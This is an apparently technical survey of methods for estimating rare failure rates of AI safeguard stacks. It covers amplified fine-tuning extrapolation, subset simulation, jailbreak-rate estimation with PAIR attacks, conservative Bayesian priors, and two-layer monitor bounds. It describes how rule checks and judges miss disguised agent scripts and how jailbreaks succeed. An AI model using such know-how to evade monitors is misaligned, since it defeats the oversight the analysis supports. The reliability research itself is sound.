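*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, October 2026) describes a method that needs only one point on the line. The method starts with two versions of a model, one from before the fine-tuning that made a failure rare and one from after.

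1. To amplify the failure, the tester takes the change that fine-tuning made to each token's log-probability and reverses it. A setting α controls how far. The fine-tuned model is at α = −1, the earlier one is at 0, and failures become common at higher values.
2. To locate a good place to measure, the tester samples outputs at many settings without grading them and calculates how far their probabilities have moved from those of the earlier model. This indicates where the logarithm of the failure rate is rising steadily, before it levels off near 100%.
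3. To estimate the rare rate, the tester grades about 1,000 new outputs at the chosen setting, α*. The share that fail is the rate P*. The slope s is the average speed at which the log-probabilities of those failing outputs change with α.

The estimate at any other setting is then

P(α) = P* × exp[s(α − α*)]

In one example, the model has to compare two secret tokens without leaking information through how long the comparison takes. At α* = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 outputs failed, or 12%. The fine-tuned model is 5.5 steps away. If the failure rate fell fivefold with each step, the fine-tuned model would fail about 1.7 times in 100,000. If it fell only fourfold, the model would fail about 5.9 times in 100,000, so a modest error in the slope more than triples the estimate.

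Reichherzer and colleagues checked 41 such estimates against direct counts, all for versions of Qwen3-8B writing short pieces of code. Of these, 37 were within a factor of three of the direct count. The method worked for rates down to about 1 in 100,000, where direct measurement can take hundreds of thousands of graded outputs. It reduces grading more than sampling, since there were about two ungraded outputs for every graded one.

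The comparison included only targets with at least five failures in the direct count, so it provides no evidence about much rarer failures. It also left out one pair of models because the method gives no estimate when more than half of the amplified outputs fail. Without this rule, the estimates for that pair would have been about 11 and 71 times too high. Reichherzer and colleagues added the rule after collecting the pair's direct counts.

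Their mathematics also shows why the estimate has no confidence bound. Besides the sampling errors, the logarithm of the estimate can be wrong by up to CΔ²/2, where Δ is the number of steps and C is the greatest curvature of the log failure rate over those steps. Over 5.5 steps, a curvature of just 0.1 could make the estimate wrong by a factor of 4.5. The tester can estimate the curvature at α*, but cannot know it further down without measuring there.

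### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Subset simulation, a method from structural engineering, does measure further down. It writes a rare probability as a product of larger ones:

P(F) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(F | Fₖ)

F is the failure, and each earlier event is a milder version of it that includes the next event, such as a score above some threshold. The tester draws ordinary samples and sets the first threshold so that a tenth of them exceed it. Markov chains that start from this tenth produce a full set of new samples above the threshold, and the tester sets the next threshold so that a tenth of those exceed it. Six steps reach an event with a probability of 1 in a million.

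*Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (Zuev, 2015) estimates the probability of a failure whose true probability is 1.27 in 10 billion, using 3,000 samples at each stage. In one run, the simulation passed nine thresholds, and 582 of the 3,000 samples at the last stage were failures. This gives an estimate of 0.1⁹ × 582/3,000, or 1.9 in 10 billion. The estimates varied a good deal between runs, but the average of 100 runs was 1.18 in 10 billion.

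*The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation* (2017) describes subset simulation as a form of extrapolation from a much larger failure region. Unlike extrapolation with a fitted line, it ends with real failures. But it assumes that the samples closest to failure at one stage lead to the failures that matter most, and *Niching Subset Simulation* (2022) gives a case where they do not. The samples move in the direction where the score rises fastest, which leads them to a minor failure region. They never reach the most probable one, so the estimated failure probability is far too low. *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (2026) says that systems that can fail in several ways, including through several components failing at once, are especially prone to this problem because the chains of samples can get trapped around one kind of failure.

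For a language model, the tester also needs a score that measures how close an answer is to being harmful. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, take theirs from the internal activity of Llama-Guard-3-8B, a model that classifies harmful text. They wanted the rate of successful jailbreaks across a whole population of users, of whom a share η are attackers. They assume that other users contribute almost nothing, so

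P(jailbreak) ≈ η × P(jailbreak | attacker)

The attackers used PAIR, a technique in which a second language model rewrites a prompt over several turns. They succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5% to 25% of attempts, depending on the turn. If 1 user in 1,000 is an attacker, the success rate across all users is 50 to 250 per million. When between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 users were attackers, the estimates differed from the reference rates by an average of 2.6%. The reference rates were uncertain by about 28%, so the true error could be considerably larger.

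The calculated failure rate is low mainly because Wang and colleagues set η, the share of users who are attackers, at 1 in 1,000. The model failed against any one attacker often enough for ordinary sampling to measure. If attackers are really 1 user in 100, the failure rate across all users is ten times higher than calculated, however good the simulation is.

The method also needed new labelled examples when the attack changed. Wang and colleagues had used labelled examples to correct for the difference between a high score and a real jailbreak. When they applied the same correction to a different style of attack, the estimate was about 42% too low. A correction based on labelled examples of the new attack reduced the error to 2.9%.

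They prove that, under certain conditions, the estimate is at least 20 times the true probability in at most 5% of runs. As with importance sampling, this result supports only a lower bound on the true probability, though they use it to justify calling the estimate a valid upper bound.

### When a common cause takes over

The trend in joint failures can change completely once one layer becomes good enough. Suppose a rule check misses 1 demand in 10 and the judge independently misses 1 in 100,000, so both miss 1 in a million by coincidence. Both also always miss disguised scripts, which make up 1 demand in 100,000. The tester weakens the judge by undoing its fine-tuning and measures the joint failure rate at the two weakest settings.

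| Judge's miss rate, scripts aside | True joint failures per million | Trend from the first two rows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10,010 | measured |
| 1 in 100 | 1,010 | measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 110 | 102 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 20 | 10 |
| 1 in 100,000 (as deployed) | 11 | 1 |

The trend gives 1 joint failure per million demands for the deployed stack, which would just meet the target, but the true rate is 11 per million. At the weak settings, almost every joint failure is an ordinary demand that the judge happened to miss, and these become ten times rarer with each step. The scripts don't become rarer, so as a common cause of failure they put a floor under the joint failure rate.

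The tester would see no sign of this problem in the measurements. With 10,000 demands at each of the two settings, the test has an 82% chance of containing no disguised script. Even if one or two scripts were among the failures, the points would fit the line very well.

Something similar seems to have happened in one of Reichherzer and colleagues' tests, where the model had to write a function that converts a file from one format to another. Fine-tuning taught it to load the file safely. Its failure rate fell from 43 in 10,000 after six training steps to 1 in 10,000 after eight, but only to 0.8 in 10,000 after nine. In all the failures counted after eight and nine steps, the function loaded the file safely but did not handle a certain error, which the fine-tuning had not addressed.

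The amplified model seldom made that mistake. For the model after nine steps, ALE estimated a failure rate of about 1 in 100,000, an eighth of the rate from the direct count. Importance sampling on the same outputs gave an estimate about 24 times too low. After eight steps, ALE's estimate was close to the direct count, but this may have been luck, because none of the programs in that count appeared among the amplified failures. The direct counts contain only five and eight failures, too few to be certain that the rate had stopped falling.

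The other methods can fail in the same way. If the test contained no script, a forecast from the ten highest scores would describe only the ordinary demands. In subset simulation, the chains would start from ordinary actions that nearly got past the judge and change them gradually, and might never reach a script.

Sorting the failures by cause and fitting a separate trend to each kind would help, because it would show that disguised scripts stay at 10 per million at every setting while the others fall. But the tester has to find a script first, and weakening the judge does not make scripts more common among the demands. The tester would need about 300,000 demands for a 95% chance of including even one script, and at the weakest setting would have to pick it out from about 3,000 other joint failures.

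## Bayesian demonstration from prior belief and failure-free tests

A Bayesian assessor combines ordinary test results with other evidence about the stack, such as its design or the record of earlier versions, whereas importance sampling and extrapolation are meant to get more information out of each test. The assessor expresses this other evidence as a prior, a probability distribution representing their beliefs about the failure rate before the tests.

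Let f(p) be the prior density for the joint failure probability p. A clean run of n independent demands again has probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so by Bayes' theorem the assessor's belief afterwards is proportional to

(1 − p)ⁿ f(p)

After 3 million demands without a failure, a failure rate of 1 in 10 million keeps 74% of its original weight, a rate of 1 in a million keeps 5%, and a rate of 1 in 100,000 keeps almost none. The assessor then rescales the weights so they add up to 1.

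The simplest prior is uniform, which treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The probability that p is at most b is then

P(p ≤ b after n clean demands) = 1 − (1 − b)ⁿ⁺¹

With a uniform prior, reaching 95% belief that the failure rate is at most 1 in a million takes 2,995,730 demands without a failure, one fewer than the zero-failure bound requires. The uniform prior is an odd thing to believe, because before any testing it gives a 90% chance that the stack fails on more than 1 demand in 10 and a one-in-a-million chance that it meets the target. People who distrust priors may still find the close agreement with the bound reassuring.

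### The chance of lasting as long again

The same reasoning can predict how long a stack will go without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered a program that fails at an unknown constant rate λ per hour and has run for t₀ hours without failing. They represented ignorance with a flat prior over all positive rates. The belief after the test then has density t₀e^(−λt₀), and the chance of surviving a further t hours is

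∫₀^∞ e^(−λt) × t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀/(t + t₀)

If an assessor starts from ignorance, a program that has run for some period without failing has an even chance of running that long again without failing. To have even odds of a billion hours without failure, the assessor must first watch the program run for a billion hours without failing.

The result for separate demands is almost identical. The service imagined earlier handles 250,000 demands a day, so 3 million demands without a joint failure cover 12 days of use. With a flat prior, the assessor should assign a probability of one half to another 12 days without a joint failure, and about 3% to a whole year without one.

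Littlewood and Strigini admitted that their flat prior was rather unrealistic, and asked what an assessor would have to believe before testing to get a better result. In their example, the program must have an even chance of surviving a million hours, but the test lasts only a thousand. They searched the gamma family, a flexible set of distributions for unknown rates, for priors that would let the program meet this requirement after the test. One such prior gave the program a 45.8% chance of surviving a million hours before any testing, and another gave it 49.9%. The test raised these chances only to 50%, so nearly all of the final belief came from the prior.

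### The least favourable prior

An assessor has to choose a prior, but few people can describe their beliefs about every possible failure rate. The prior's shape has consequences that the assessor may not intend. Salako and Zhao compare several beta priors that all have an average failure rate of 1 in 10,000. One gives a 60% chance that the true rate is no higher than this average, and another gives 83%.

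*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced conservative Bayesian inference to deal with this. The assessor states only the few beliefs they can defend, and the method gives the least favourable conclusion across all priors that match those beliefs.

In the simplest case, the assessor assigns probability θ to the stack being fault-free, meaning that no demand it can face ends in joint failure. The assessor makes no assumption about how the remaining 1 − θ is spread over the possible failure rates. The claim is that p is at most b.

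1. A fault-free stack is certain to pass n tests, so its share of the belief keeps its full weight, θ.
2. The remaining belief does the most damage if the stack breaks the claim but is still likely to pass the tests. Among the rates above b, those closest to b are the most likely to produce a clean run.
3. The least favourable prior therefore puts all of the remaining 1 − θ just above b, where a clean run has a probability of almost exactly (1 − b)ⁿ.

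By Bayes' theorem, the assessor's belief in the claim after n clean demands is at least

θ / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ)

The next table gives the number of clean demands needed for a claim of 1 in a million.

| Prior probability that the stack is fault-free (θ) | Demands for 95% belief | Demands for 99% belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 750,000 | 2.4 million |
| 0.5 | 2.9 million | 4.6 million |
| 0.1 | 5.1 million | 6.8 million |
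| 0.01 | 7.5 million | 9.2 million |

With a θ of 0.5, the Bayesian method needs almost as many tests as the zero-failure bound, and with a lower θ it needs more. The number rises slowly as θ falls, so an assessor who gives fault-freeness a 1% chance needs only about two and a half times as many tests as one who gives it 50%. If θ is zero, no number of tests is enough, because the least favourable prior puts all of the belief just above b.

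A failure-free run of n demands multiplies the odds that the claim is true by at least 1/(1 − b)ⁿ, which is about 2.1 for 750,000 demands and 20 for 3 million. An assessor with θ = 0.9 starts at odds of 9 to 1 and needs 19 to 1 for 95% belief.

Bishop and colleagues first developed the method to answer a different question, namely what failure probability an engineer should assume for the next demand. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure that p is at most 1 in a million and can say nothing about the other 5%. Before any tests, the least favourable prior has the stack failing every time in that 5% of cases, so the engineer must assume a failure probability of about 1 in 20. After 100,000 clean demands, the figure falls to about 1.2 in a million. Testing quickly rules out a very high failure rate but is slow to distinguish 1 in a million from 2 in a million.

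That figure can't fall below 1 in a million, however long testing continues, unless the assessor also gives some probability to fault-freeness or to a specific lower rate. The least favourable prior also differs for each question. Bishop and colleagues warn that an assessor can't predict the next thousand demands by raising the conservative figure for the next demand to a power.

### How one failure can undo the claim

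A fault-free stack can't fail, so a single joint failure reduces θ to zero. The assessor never described the remaining belief, so the least favourable prior puts all of it above b. The guaranteed belief in the claim then falls to zero and stays there, even if the next billion demands all succeed.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, worked out the general conditions under which this happens. They calculated the lowest probability that software will handle its next m demands correctly, given its past successes and failures and what the assessor believes about a few ranges of failure rates. If the assessor has described only two ranges and the software has failed once, this probability is zero no matter how many successes the software has had. They argue that this result shows the assessor's stated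 beliefs are too weak to exclude a very bad explanation, and they reject the complaint that it is too conservative.

To regain confidence after a failure, the assessor needs a reason to believe that the software is very reliable but imperfect, so that p has a lower limit above zero as well as an upper limit. A belief that p lies between zero and 1 in 2 million doesn't help, because the least favourable prior can put p so close to zero that the observed failure would have been almost impossible.

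Suppose an assessor gives a 50% chance to the stack being fault-free and a 25% chance to a failure rate between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 2 million, and leaves the other 25% unspecified. The assessor can reach 95% belief that the rate is at most 1 in a million after 2.1 million demands with no joint failure, or after 7.3 million with exactly one. An assessor who gives a 50% chance to the stack being fault-free and leaves the rest unspecified needs 2.9 million demands with no joint failure, and can never reach 95% belief if one occurs.

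The range must also be low enough to be useful. In one of Salako and Muhammad's examples, the assessor wants to know whether the software will survive about 10,000 more demands after a failure. If the highest dividing line in the assessor's stated beliefs is a failure probability of 1 in 100,000 per demand, further successes can raise the guaranteed chance of survival to at most 90%. If it is 1 in 1,000, they can raise that chance to at most about 1 in 22,000.

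They also compared how much testing is needed to support a claim of a 99% chance of handling the next 46 demands, with a full uniform prior and with a prior known only in three ranges.

| Failures seen | Total demands, full uniform prior | Total demands, three ranges known |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 |

The three ranges are consistent with the uniform prior, so the difference between the columns comes from not knowing how belief is spread within the ranges. Repairing the stack after a failure doesn't remove that difference. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work by Littlewood and Wright showing that counting the failure and assuming the repair had no effect is more conservative than fixing the fault and restarting the count.

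A claim based only on fault-freeness is therefore fragile for AI safeguards. A stack that fails on 1 demand in 10 million is ten times better than the target, but it has a 63% chance of at least one joint failure in 10 million demands. After such a failure, the assessor would have to abandon the claim that the stack meets the target, even though it does.

### Tests that share an outcome

All of these calculations treat the tests as independent. Salako and Zhao let the assessor doubt this, using a simple model in which each test's outcome can depend on the one before. The model has two parameters, the failure probability p and λ, which here is the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. If λ equals p, the tests are independent. If λ is larger, successes and failures tend to come in runs. If λ = 1, every test has the same outcome as the first. A failure-free series then has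 probability 1 − p whatever its length, so a million tests provide no more information than one.

Let d be the assessor's prior probability that the outcomes are positively correlated. The least favourable prior gives all of d to a stack that fails slightly more often than b and whose tests all come out alike. For a stack that may be fault-free, the result in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* is

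θ / (θ + (1 − θ − d)(1 − b)ⁿ + (1 − b)d)

The middle term in the denominator shrinks as failure-free tests accumulate, but the last term doesn't. Belief in the claim therefore approaches a ceiling of θ/(θ + (1 − b)d), which is very nearly θ/(θ + d).

| θ | Ceiling with a 1% doubt about independence | Ceiling with a 5% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 98.9% | 94.7% |
| 0.5 | 98.0% | 90.9% |
| 0.1 | 90.9% | 66.7% |
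| 0.01 | 50.0% | 16.7% |

An assessor with θ = 0.9 and a 5% doubt can never reach 95% belief, although 750,000 failure-free tests would be enough without the doubt. Reducing the doubt to 4% makes 95% belief possible, but only after about 2.1 million tests. A small θ, which seemed acceptable when the tests were independent, now prevents the assessor from making a strong claim.

Salako and Zhao found that if the assessor is sure that the stack has some faults, confidence in it rises with the first clean tests, peaks, and then falls towards zero. Even a very good stack is unlikely to pass an extremely long test if its failure rate is above zero, so as the clean run grows, other explanations become more likely, such as that the tests were all easy or that the grader can't recognise the failures. In one example with 100,000 clean tests, a doubt of only 0.35% raised the 99% bound on the failure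 rate from 4.7 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

When tests may be correlated, a few failures can help the assessor by showing that the tests don't all have the same outcome. In an autonomous-vehicle example in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, confidence in the claim eventually fell as the run of tests without a failure grew indefinitely, but it could approach certainty if some failures were followed by enough successes. Failures can help in this way only if the assessor began with enough belief in a low but nonzero failure rate. If the assessor relied entirely on the software being fault-free, the same failures would remove the basis for the claim.

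The assessor's suspicion that tests are negatively correlated, so that failures tend to alternate with successes, made no noticeable difference after a run of tests without failures. This is because negatively correlated tests would probably have produced a failure.

### Near-duplicate prompts

Reworded prompts are a common source of such correlation, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) describes a standard correction for it. If prompts come in families of average size m, and outcomes within a family have correlation ρ, then n prompts carry about as much information as

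n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Take the earlier example of 3,000 scenarios, each written in 1,000 ways. With ρ = 0.1, the 3 million demands count as about 30,000. An assessor who started at θ = 0.9 would then end at about 90.3%, having gained almost nothing. Even with ρ = 0.01, the effective number is only 273,000 and the final belief is 92.2%.

The correction is only approximate for very rare failures, and it requires a value for ρ. The tester can't estimate ρ when every test succeeds, because the results look the same whether the prompts are independent or all share one outcome. The estimate has to come from a weaker stack that does fail, or from the prompts themselves. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) takes the second approach for jailbreaks, measuring how many distinctive building blocks each pair of prompts shares. By its formula, 1,000 equally weighted prompts with an overlap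 of 0.5 between every pair count as only about two. But two prompts can be built alike and still produce different outcomes, so overlap measures dependence only indirectly.

Angell and colleagues found that the wording of a request can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer, so testing a thousand wordings of the same request may reveal a weakness that a single wording would miss. But it provides little evidence about scenarios the tester left out.

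Repeated answers to one prompt need the same care because they may not be independent. Anthropic tested Claude 2, one of its earlier models, on 328 prompts with five answers each, and counted four prompts as failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the failure rate per prompt. The rate per answer can't be calculated because the published count doesn't show how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful. Treating all 1,640 as independent would make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

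### Where a belief in fault-freeness could come from

For some software, a high θ is reasonable. An engineer might argue that a small program has a simple job and that formal checks have verified its code, so its developers may have got it completely right. Bishop and colleagues think experts would be more comfortable with this argument than with the argument that a complex program must contain faults but will almost never fail. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, add that good engineering practice, which avoids and removes bugs, is evidence that a program may be perfect but not direct evidence of how often an imperfect one fails.

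There is no comparable argument for learned safeguards. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* treats autonomous vehicle software as software that nobody can expect to be fault-free, because it relies on imperfect machine learning to perform a complex task. Angell and colleagues found that language models also sometimes fail on requests they usually refuse. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports such intermittent failures even at temperature zero, the least random setting.

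These experiments tested models alone, and a stack can be free of joint failures even if each of its layers has faults. But this is hard to achieve with the agent's two gates. If the judge samples its verdict from a language model's probabilities, it usually has some tiny chance of allowing any action, so the stack is exactly fault-free only if the rule check stops every harmful action the agent might attempt. When agents can disguise their commands, the rule check is unlikely to stop them all, so θ should be close to zero.

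The assessor could reply that exact perfection isn't necessary. Suppose θ is instead the probability that p is at most some very low rate ε. If the tests are independent, belief in the claim after n clean demands is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / (θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ)

Suppose the assessor starts with 90% belief (θ = 0.9) that the failure rate is no higher than ε. If ε is 1 in a billion, reaching 95% belief in a rate of 1 in a million still takes about 750,000 failure-free demands. If ε is 1 in 2 million, it takes 1.5 million. The method therefore still works when a small failure rate is allowed, but the assessor now has to defend a 90% belief in a rate even lower than the one they want to demonstrate. Bishop and colleagues note that experts are very poor at estimating such extreme values.

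The developer's record is another possible source of prior belief. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that had met its reliability requirement in all n of its previous uses. If we start out ignorant about the method, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 90% requires eight earlier stacks that are all known to have met the requirement, and establishing that for even one stack could take millions of demands.

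The new stack must also resemble the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two software projects are. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, counts a language model's weights, its instructions, the filters and the request routing as parts of the system being assessed, so a change to any of them makes the past record weaker evidence.

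### Judgement and its limits

The strongest argument for conservative priors is that they make clear which belief a claim depends on. An ordinary prior involves many assumptions about its shape, and a critic may struggle to tell which ones matter. With a conservative prior, the conclusion holds for every prior that assigns probability θ to there being no faults, so the critic can focus on θ.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) have a similar motive in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*. They regard the choice of a single prior as controversial, so they calculate results for a set of priors and report the range. Their method assumes that each task starts in a fresh session, and they say that agents whose memory or tools connect one task to the next need a different model.

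The objection is that a conservative method is conservative only about the parts of the prior that the assessor did not specify, and it accepts the stated prior belief θ. Suppose an assessor states θ = 0.9, runs 750,000 tests without a failure and reports 95% belief that the stack meets the target. If the evidence justified only θ = 0.5, the same tests support a belief of about 68%. Further calculation would not reveal the mistake, because it lies in the assessor's judgement before the tests.

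Experts can also disagree about such judgements even with a great deal of evidence. The computer-based protection system at Sizewell B was originally allowed no more than 1 failure per 10,000 demands. Bishop and colleagues recount that nuclear experts could not agree that its development process, testing and analysis supported this figure with enough confidence. The regulators eventually accepted a claim of 1 in 1,000, after a review found that the plant would still be safe enough.

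Some practitioners share Daniels and Tudor's doubts about failure rates for software. Littlewood and Strigini answered such doubts in their 2011 article by arguing that a calculation showing little reason for confidence is useful in itself.

That answer is a convincing reason to do the calculation, but it doesn't supply a value for θ. For learned safeguards, the formula is probably most useful when solved for θ, to show how much prior belief a claim requires. To report 95% belief in a failure rate of at most 1 in a million after 10,000 independent, failure-free demands, a developer must have started with a θ of 94.95%. After a million such demands, the required θ is still 87.5%.

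## What design analysis adds when one layer may be free of faults

A stack of safeguards has no joint failures if even one layer stops every demand. This is hard to show when most of the layers are learned models, but one layer may be simple enough to analyse completely. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) works out how much such a layer adds to a system's reliability.

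The idea that one layer may be free of faults came from Sizewell B, a nuclear station with two protection systems that could each shut down the reactor alone. The primary system ran about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that it had no faults. The secondary system was hard-wired and did much less, so its designers might have got it completely right.

### The bound

Call the complex layer A and the simple one B. Let p_A be the probability that A misses a demand, and let q be the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand it would miss. A joint failure requires A to miss and B to be imperfect, so

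P(joint failure) ≤ P(A misses and B is imperfect) = p_A × q

The inequality allows for the worst case, in which an imperfect B misses everything that A misses. The equality holds because whether B is perfect does not depend on the demand, even when a hard demand makes A more likely to miss. When both layers are fallible, by contrast, a hard demand makes both more likely to miss.

If A misses 1 demand in 1,000 and there is a 1% chance that B is imperfect, the bound on their joint failure rate is 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000. Supporting that rate by testing the whole stack would take about 300,000 demands without a failure. If analysis of B supports the 1% figure, testing only has to support A's rate, which takes about 3,000.

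The result averages a 99% chance that the stack never fails with a 1% chance that it fails on as many as 1 demand in 1,000. For the service with 250,000 demands a day, the bad case could mean 250 joint failures a day. The stack has at least a 99% chance of getting through a million demands without a joint failure, whereas a stack that failed at a steady rate of 1 in 100,000 would have about a 1 in 20,000 chance.

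To bring the bound down to 1 in a million, the developer would have to reduce q to 0.1% or improve A tenfold.

### Evidence for a 1% chance of imperfection

Littlewood and Rushby would want a formal specification, good reasons to believe it captures the properties that matter for safety, and a machine-checked proof that the implementation satisfies it. They would also want tests without failures. The assessor then has to consider what the proof leaves out. It may cover only an abstract design and not the code that runs, and the proof tools may have faults. Littlewood and Rushby think values of q between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 are credible for suitable software, but they admit that nobody has experience of assessing such probabilities.

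In *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues propose using the record of earlier, similar systems as another source of evidence. That record would have to be long, because by the (n + 1)/(n + 2) rule for development methods, an assessor who starts out ignorant needs 98 earlier gates, all known to be perfect, to be 99% sure that the next one is perfect.

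A single miss by B during final testing ends the claim that B may be free of faults. Popov (2021), in *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system*, points out that testers can overlook such a miss if they record only whether the whole system succeeded, because A may have caught the demand that B missed. Popov also found a problem with the worst-case assumption that an imperfect B always misses what A misses. Under this assumption, one demand that A misses and B catches would prove that B is perfect. The assumption is safe for deriving the bound, but an assessor should not use it to draw conclusions from test results.

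Testing does surprisingly little to show that B is perfect. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which the assessor starts with an upper limit of about 10% on q. Running 100,000 tests without a failure lowers the limit to 2.8%, but 10 million tests lower it no further, because a gate with an extremely low failure rate would probably pass all those tests too.

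Their solution is to ask only that B be "quasi-perfect", with a failure rate no higher than some very small ε. If q is now the probability that B falls short of this, the bound becomes

P(joint failure) ≤ ε(1 − q) + p_A × q

With ε set at 1 in a million, the same 10 million tests lower the limit on q from about 10% to about 1 in a million. However, Zhao and colleagues found that the change seems to help mainly when there are more than 1/ε tests. With that many tests, the assessor hardly needs A, because about 3 million failure-free tests of B alone would support a failure rate of 1 in a million with 95% confidence, and the stack cannot fail more often than B does. Testing a simple gate should also be much cheaper than testing the whole stack, though it requires just as many realistic demands.

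Zhao and colleagues suggest choosing ε so that B would probably never fail in its working life. For a reactor that is expected to face 100 demands in 50 years, an ε of 1 in 10,000 gives a 99% chance of no failures. The AI service would meet about 91 million demands in one year, so it would need an ε of about 1 in 9 billion to have the same chance of no failures in that year.

### When doubts about the two layers are linked

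The bound treats p_A and q as known numbers, but an assessor has only beliefs about them, and those beliefs may be linked. Littlewood and Rushby give the example of an assessor who sees A fail in testing, wonders whether the developers understood the requirements, and begins to doubt B as well.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the developers misunderstood the threat. If they did, A misses 1 demand in 100 and B has a 10% chance of being imperfect. If they did not, both probabilities are practically zero. On average, A misses 1 demand in 1,000 and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, as in the worked example. But the assessor's probability of joint failure is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000, which is ten times the 1 in 100,000 given by multiplying the averages.

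Littlewood and Rushby add a term C to the bound for everything that could undermine both channels, such as a misunderstood requirement or a shared component, making the bound approximately C + p_A × q. They use 1 in 100,000 for C, a limit that British nuclear guidance recommends for common causes, and their example comes to about 2 in 100,000. With that C, no improvement to A or B could bring the bound to 1 in a million. They think a smaller C, such as 1 in 10 million, could be plausible for common causes alone, but they chose the larger value to also cover any link between the assessor's doubts.

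In *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), of City University London, later proved a bound that holds however the doubts are linked. The rule is to multiply the claims and add the doubts. If an assessor is 95% confident that A misses fewer than 1 demand in 100,000, and 95% confident that q is below 1%, the product can exceed 1 in 10 million only if at least one of these beliefs is wrong. The chance of that is at most 5% plus 5%, so the assessor can be at least 90% confident that the joint failure probability is below 1 in 10 million.

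The same beliefs limit the probability of joint failure on the next demand only to about 5%. This is the worst case, in which the two 5% doubts coincide, A always fails and B is certainly imperfect. If the assessor is also certain that A misses no more than 1 demand in 1,000 and that q is at most 10%, Littlewood and Povyakalo's formula lowers the limit to about 5 in a million. An outer limit that the assessor can defend is therefore far more useful here than a slightly better estimate.

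They also show that an assessor who adds one standard deviation to each average before multiplying always gets a valid upper limit. In the example of the misunderstood threat, this gives 0.004 × 0.04, or 160 in a million, compared with a true value of 100 in a million.

### Two layers that both have faults

Many stacks have no layer that could plausibly be perfect. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2012) considered two fallible channels in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system* (pfd stands for probability of failure on demand). Engineers had told them about a system that was allowed to fail on no more than 1 demand in a million. The engineers had multiplied deliberately pessimistic failure probabilities of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 for its two channels, hoping the pessimism would outweigh any dependence between the channels' failures. Littlewood and Povyakalo objected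 that nobody could tell whether it did.

They ask the assessor for one number instead. This is d, the doubt that the channels' failures are "not worse than independent", or in other words the probability that both fail together more often than independence predicts. In the worst case, the weaker channel then adds nothing, so before any tests of the whole system

P(joint failure) ≤ (1 − d) × p_A p_B + d × min(p_A, p_B)

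Here p_B is B's miss rate. If each layer misses 1 demand in 1,000 and d is 10%, the limit is about 1 in 10,000. After 2,000 demands without a joint failure, the limit falls to about 21 in a million, because heavily dependent layers would probably have failed together by then.

For layers that miss 1 demand in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, the next table shows the largest initial doubt an assessor can have and still bring the limit down to 1 in a million.

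| Demands without a joint failure | Largest initial doubt (d) |
|---|---|
| 1,055 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 2.4% |
| 43,667 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 21% |

These numbers are far below the 3 million demands needed to test the stack directly, but they support a weaker claim. The testing puts a limit on the probability that the stack fails on the next demand, but doesn't bound its failure rate with 95% confidence. The calculation also assumes that both layers' miss rates are known. Finally, the layers must be better than the target would require if they failed independently. If each misses 1 demand in 1,000, independent failures would only just meet the target, so no amount of testing is enough.

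The hardest part is justifying the value of d. Littlewood and Povyakalo found only one source of data, Knight and Leveson's 27 radar programs. For 139 of 162 pairs of programs, a statistical test did not reject the hypothesis that failures were no worse than independent, which suggests a doubt of about 14%. That figure is probably too low, because when programs rarely fail, not detecting dependence between them is weak evidence that they are independent.

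For two language-model judges, d should be close to 100% because their misses overlapped so heavily in Yang's experiment. It may be lower for the rule layer and a judge, but Yang's results could not justify a doubt as low as 1%.

### Which AI safeguards could be B

The possibly perfect layer has to be simple, and a developer has to be able to define exactly what harm it prevents. AI safeguards differ greatly in how well they meet these conditions.

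| Safeguard | What perfection would require | Could it be B? |
|---|---|---|
| Permission check | Refusing every action outside a fixed set of rights | Yes, if the code is small and the rights are narrow |
| Isolation | Leaving no route out of the closed environment | Perhaps, if the environment is simple |
| Formally verified gate | Enforcing a policy that covers every harmful action | Yes, if the policy is complete |
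| Pattern-matching rules | Listing a pattern for every harmful command | No |
| Learned classifier | Recognising every harmful action | No |

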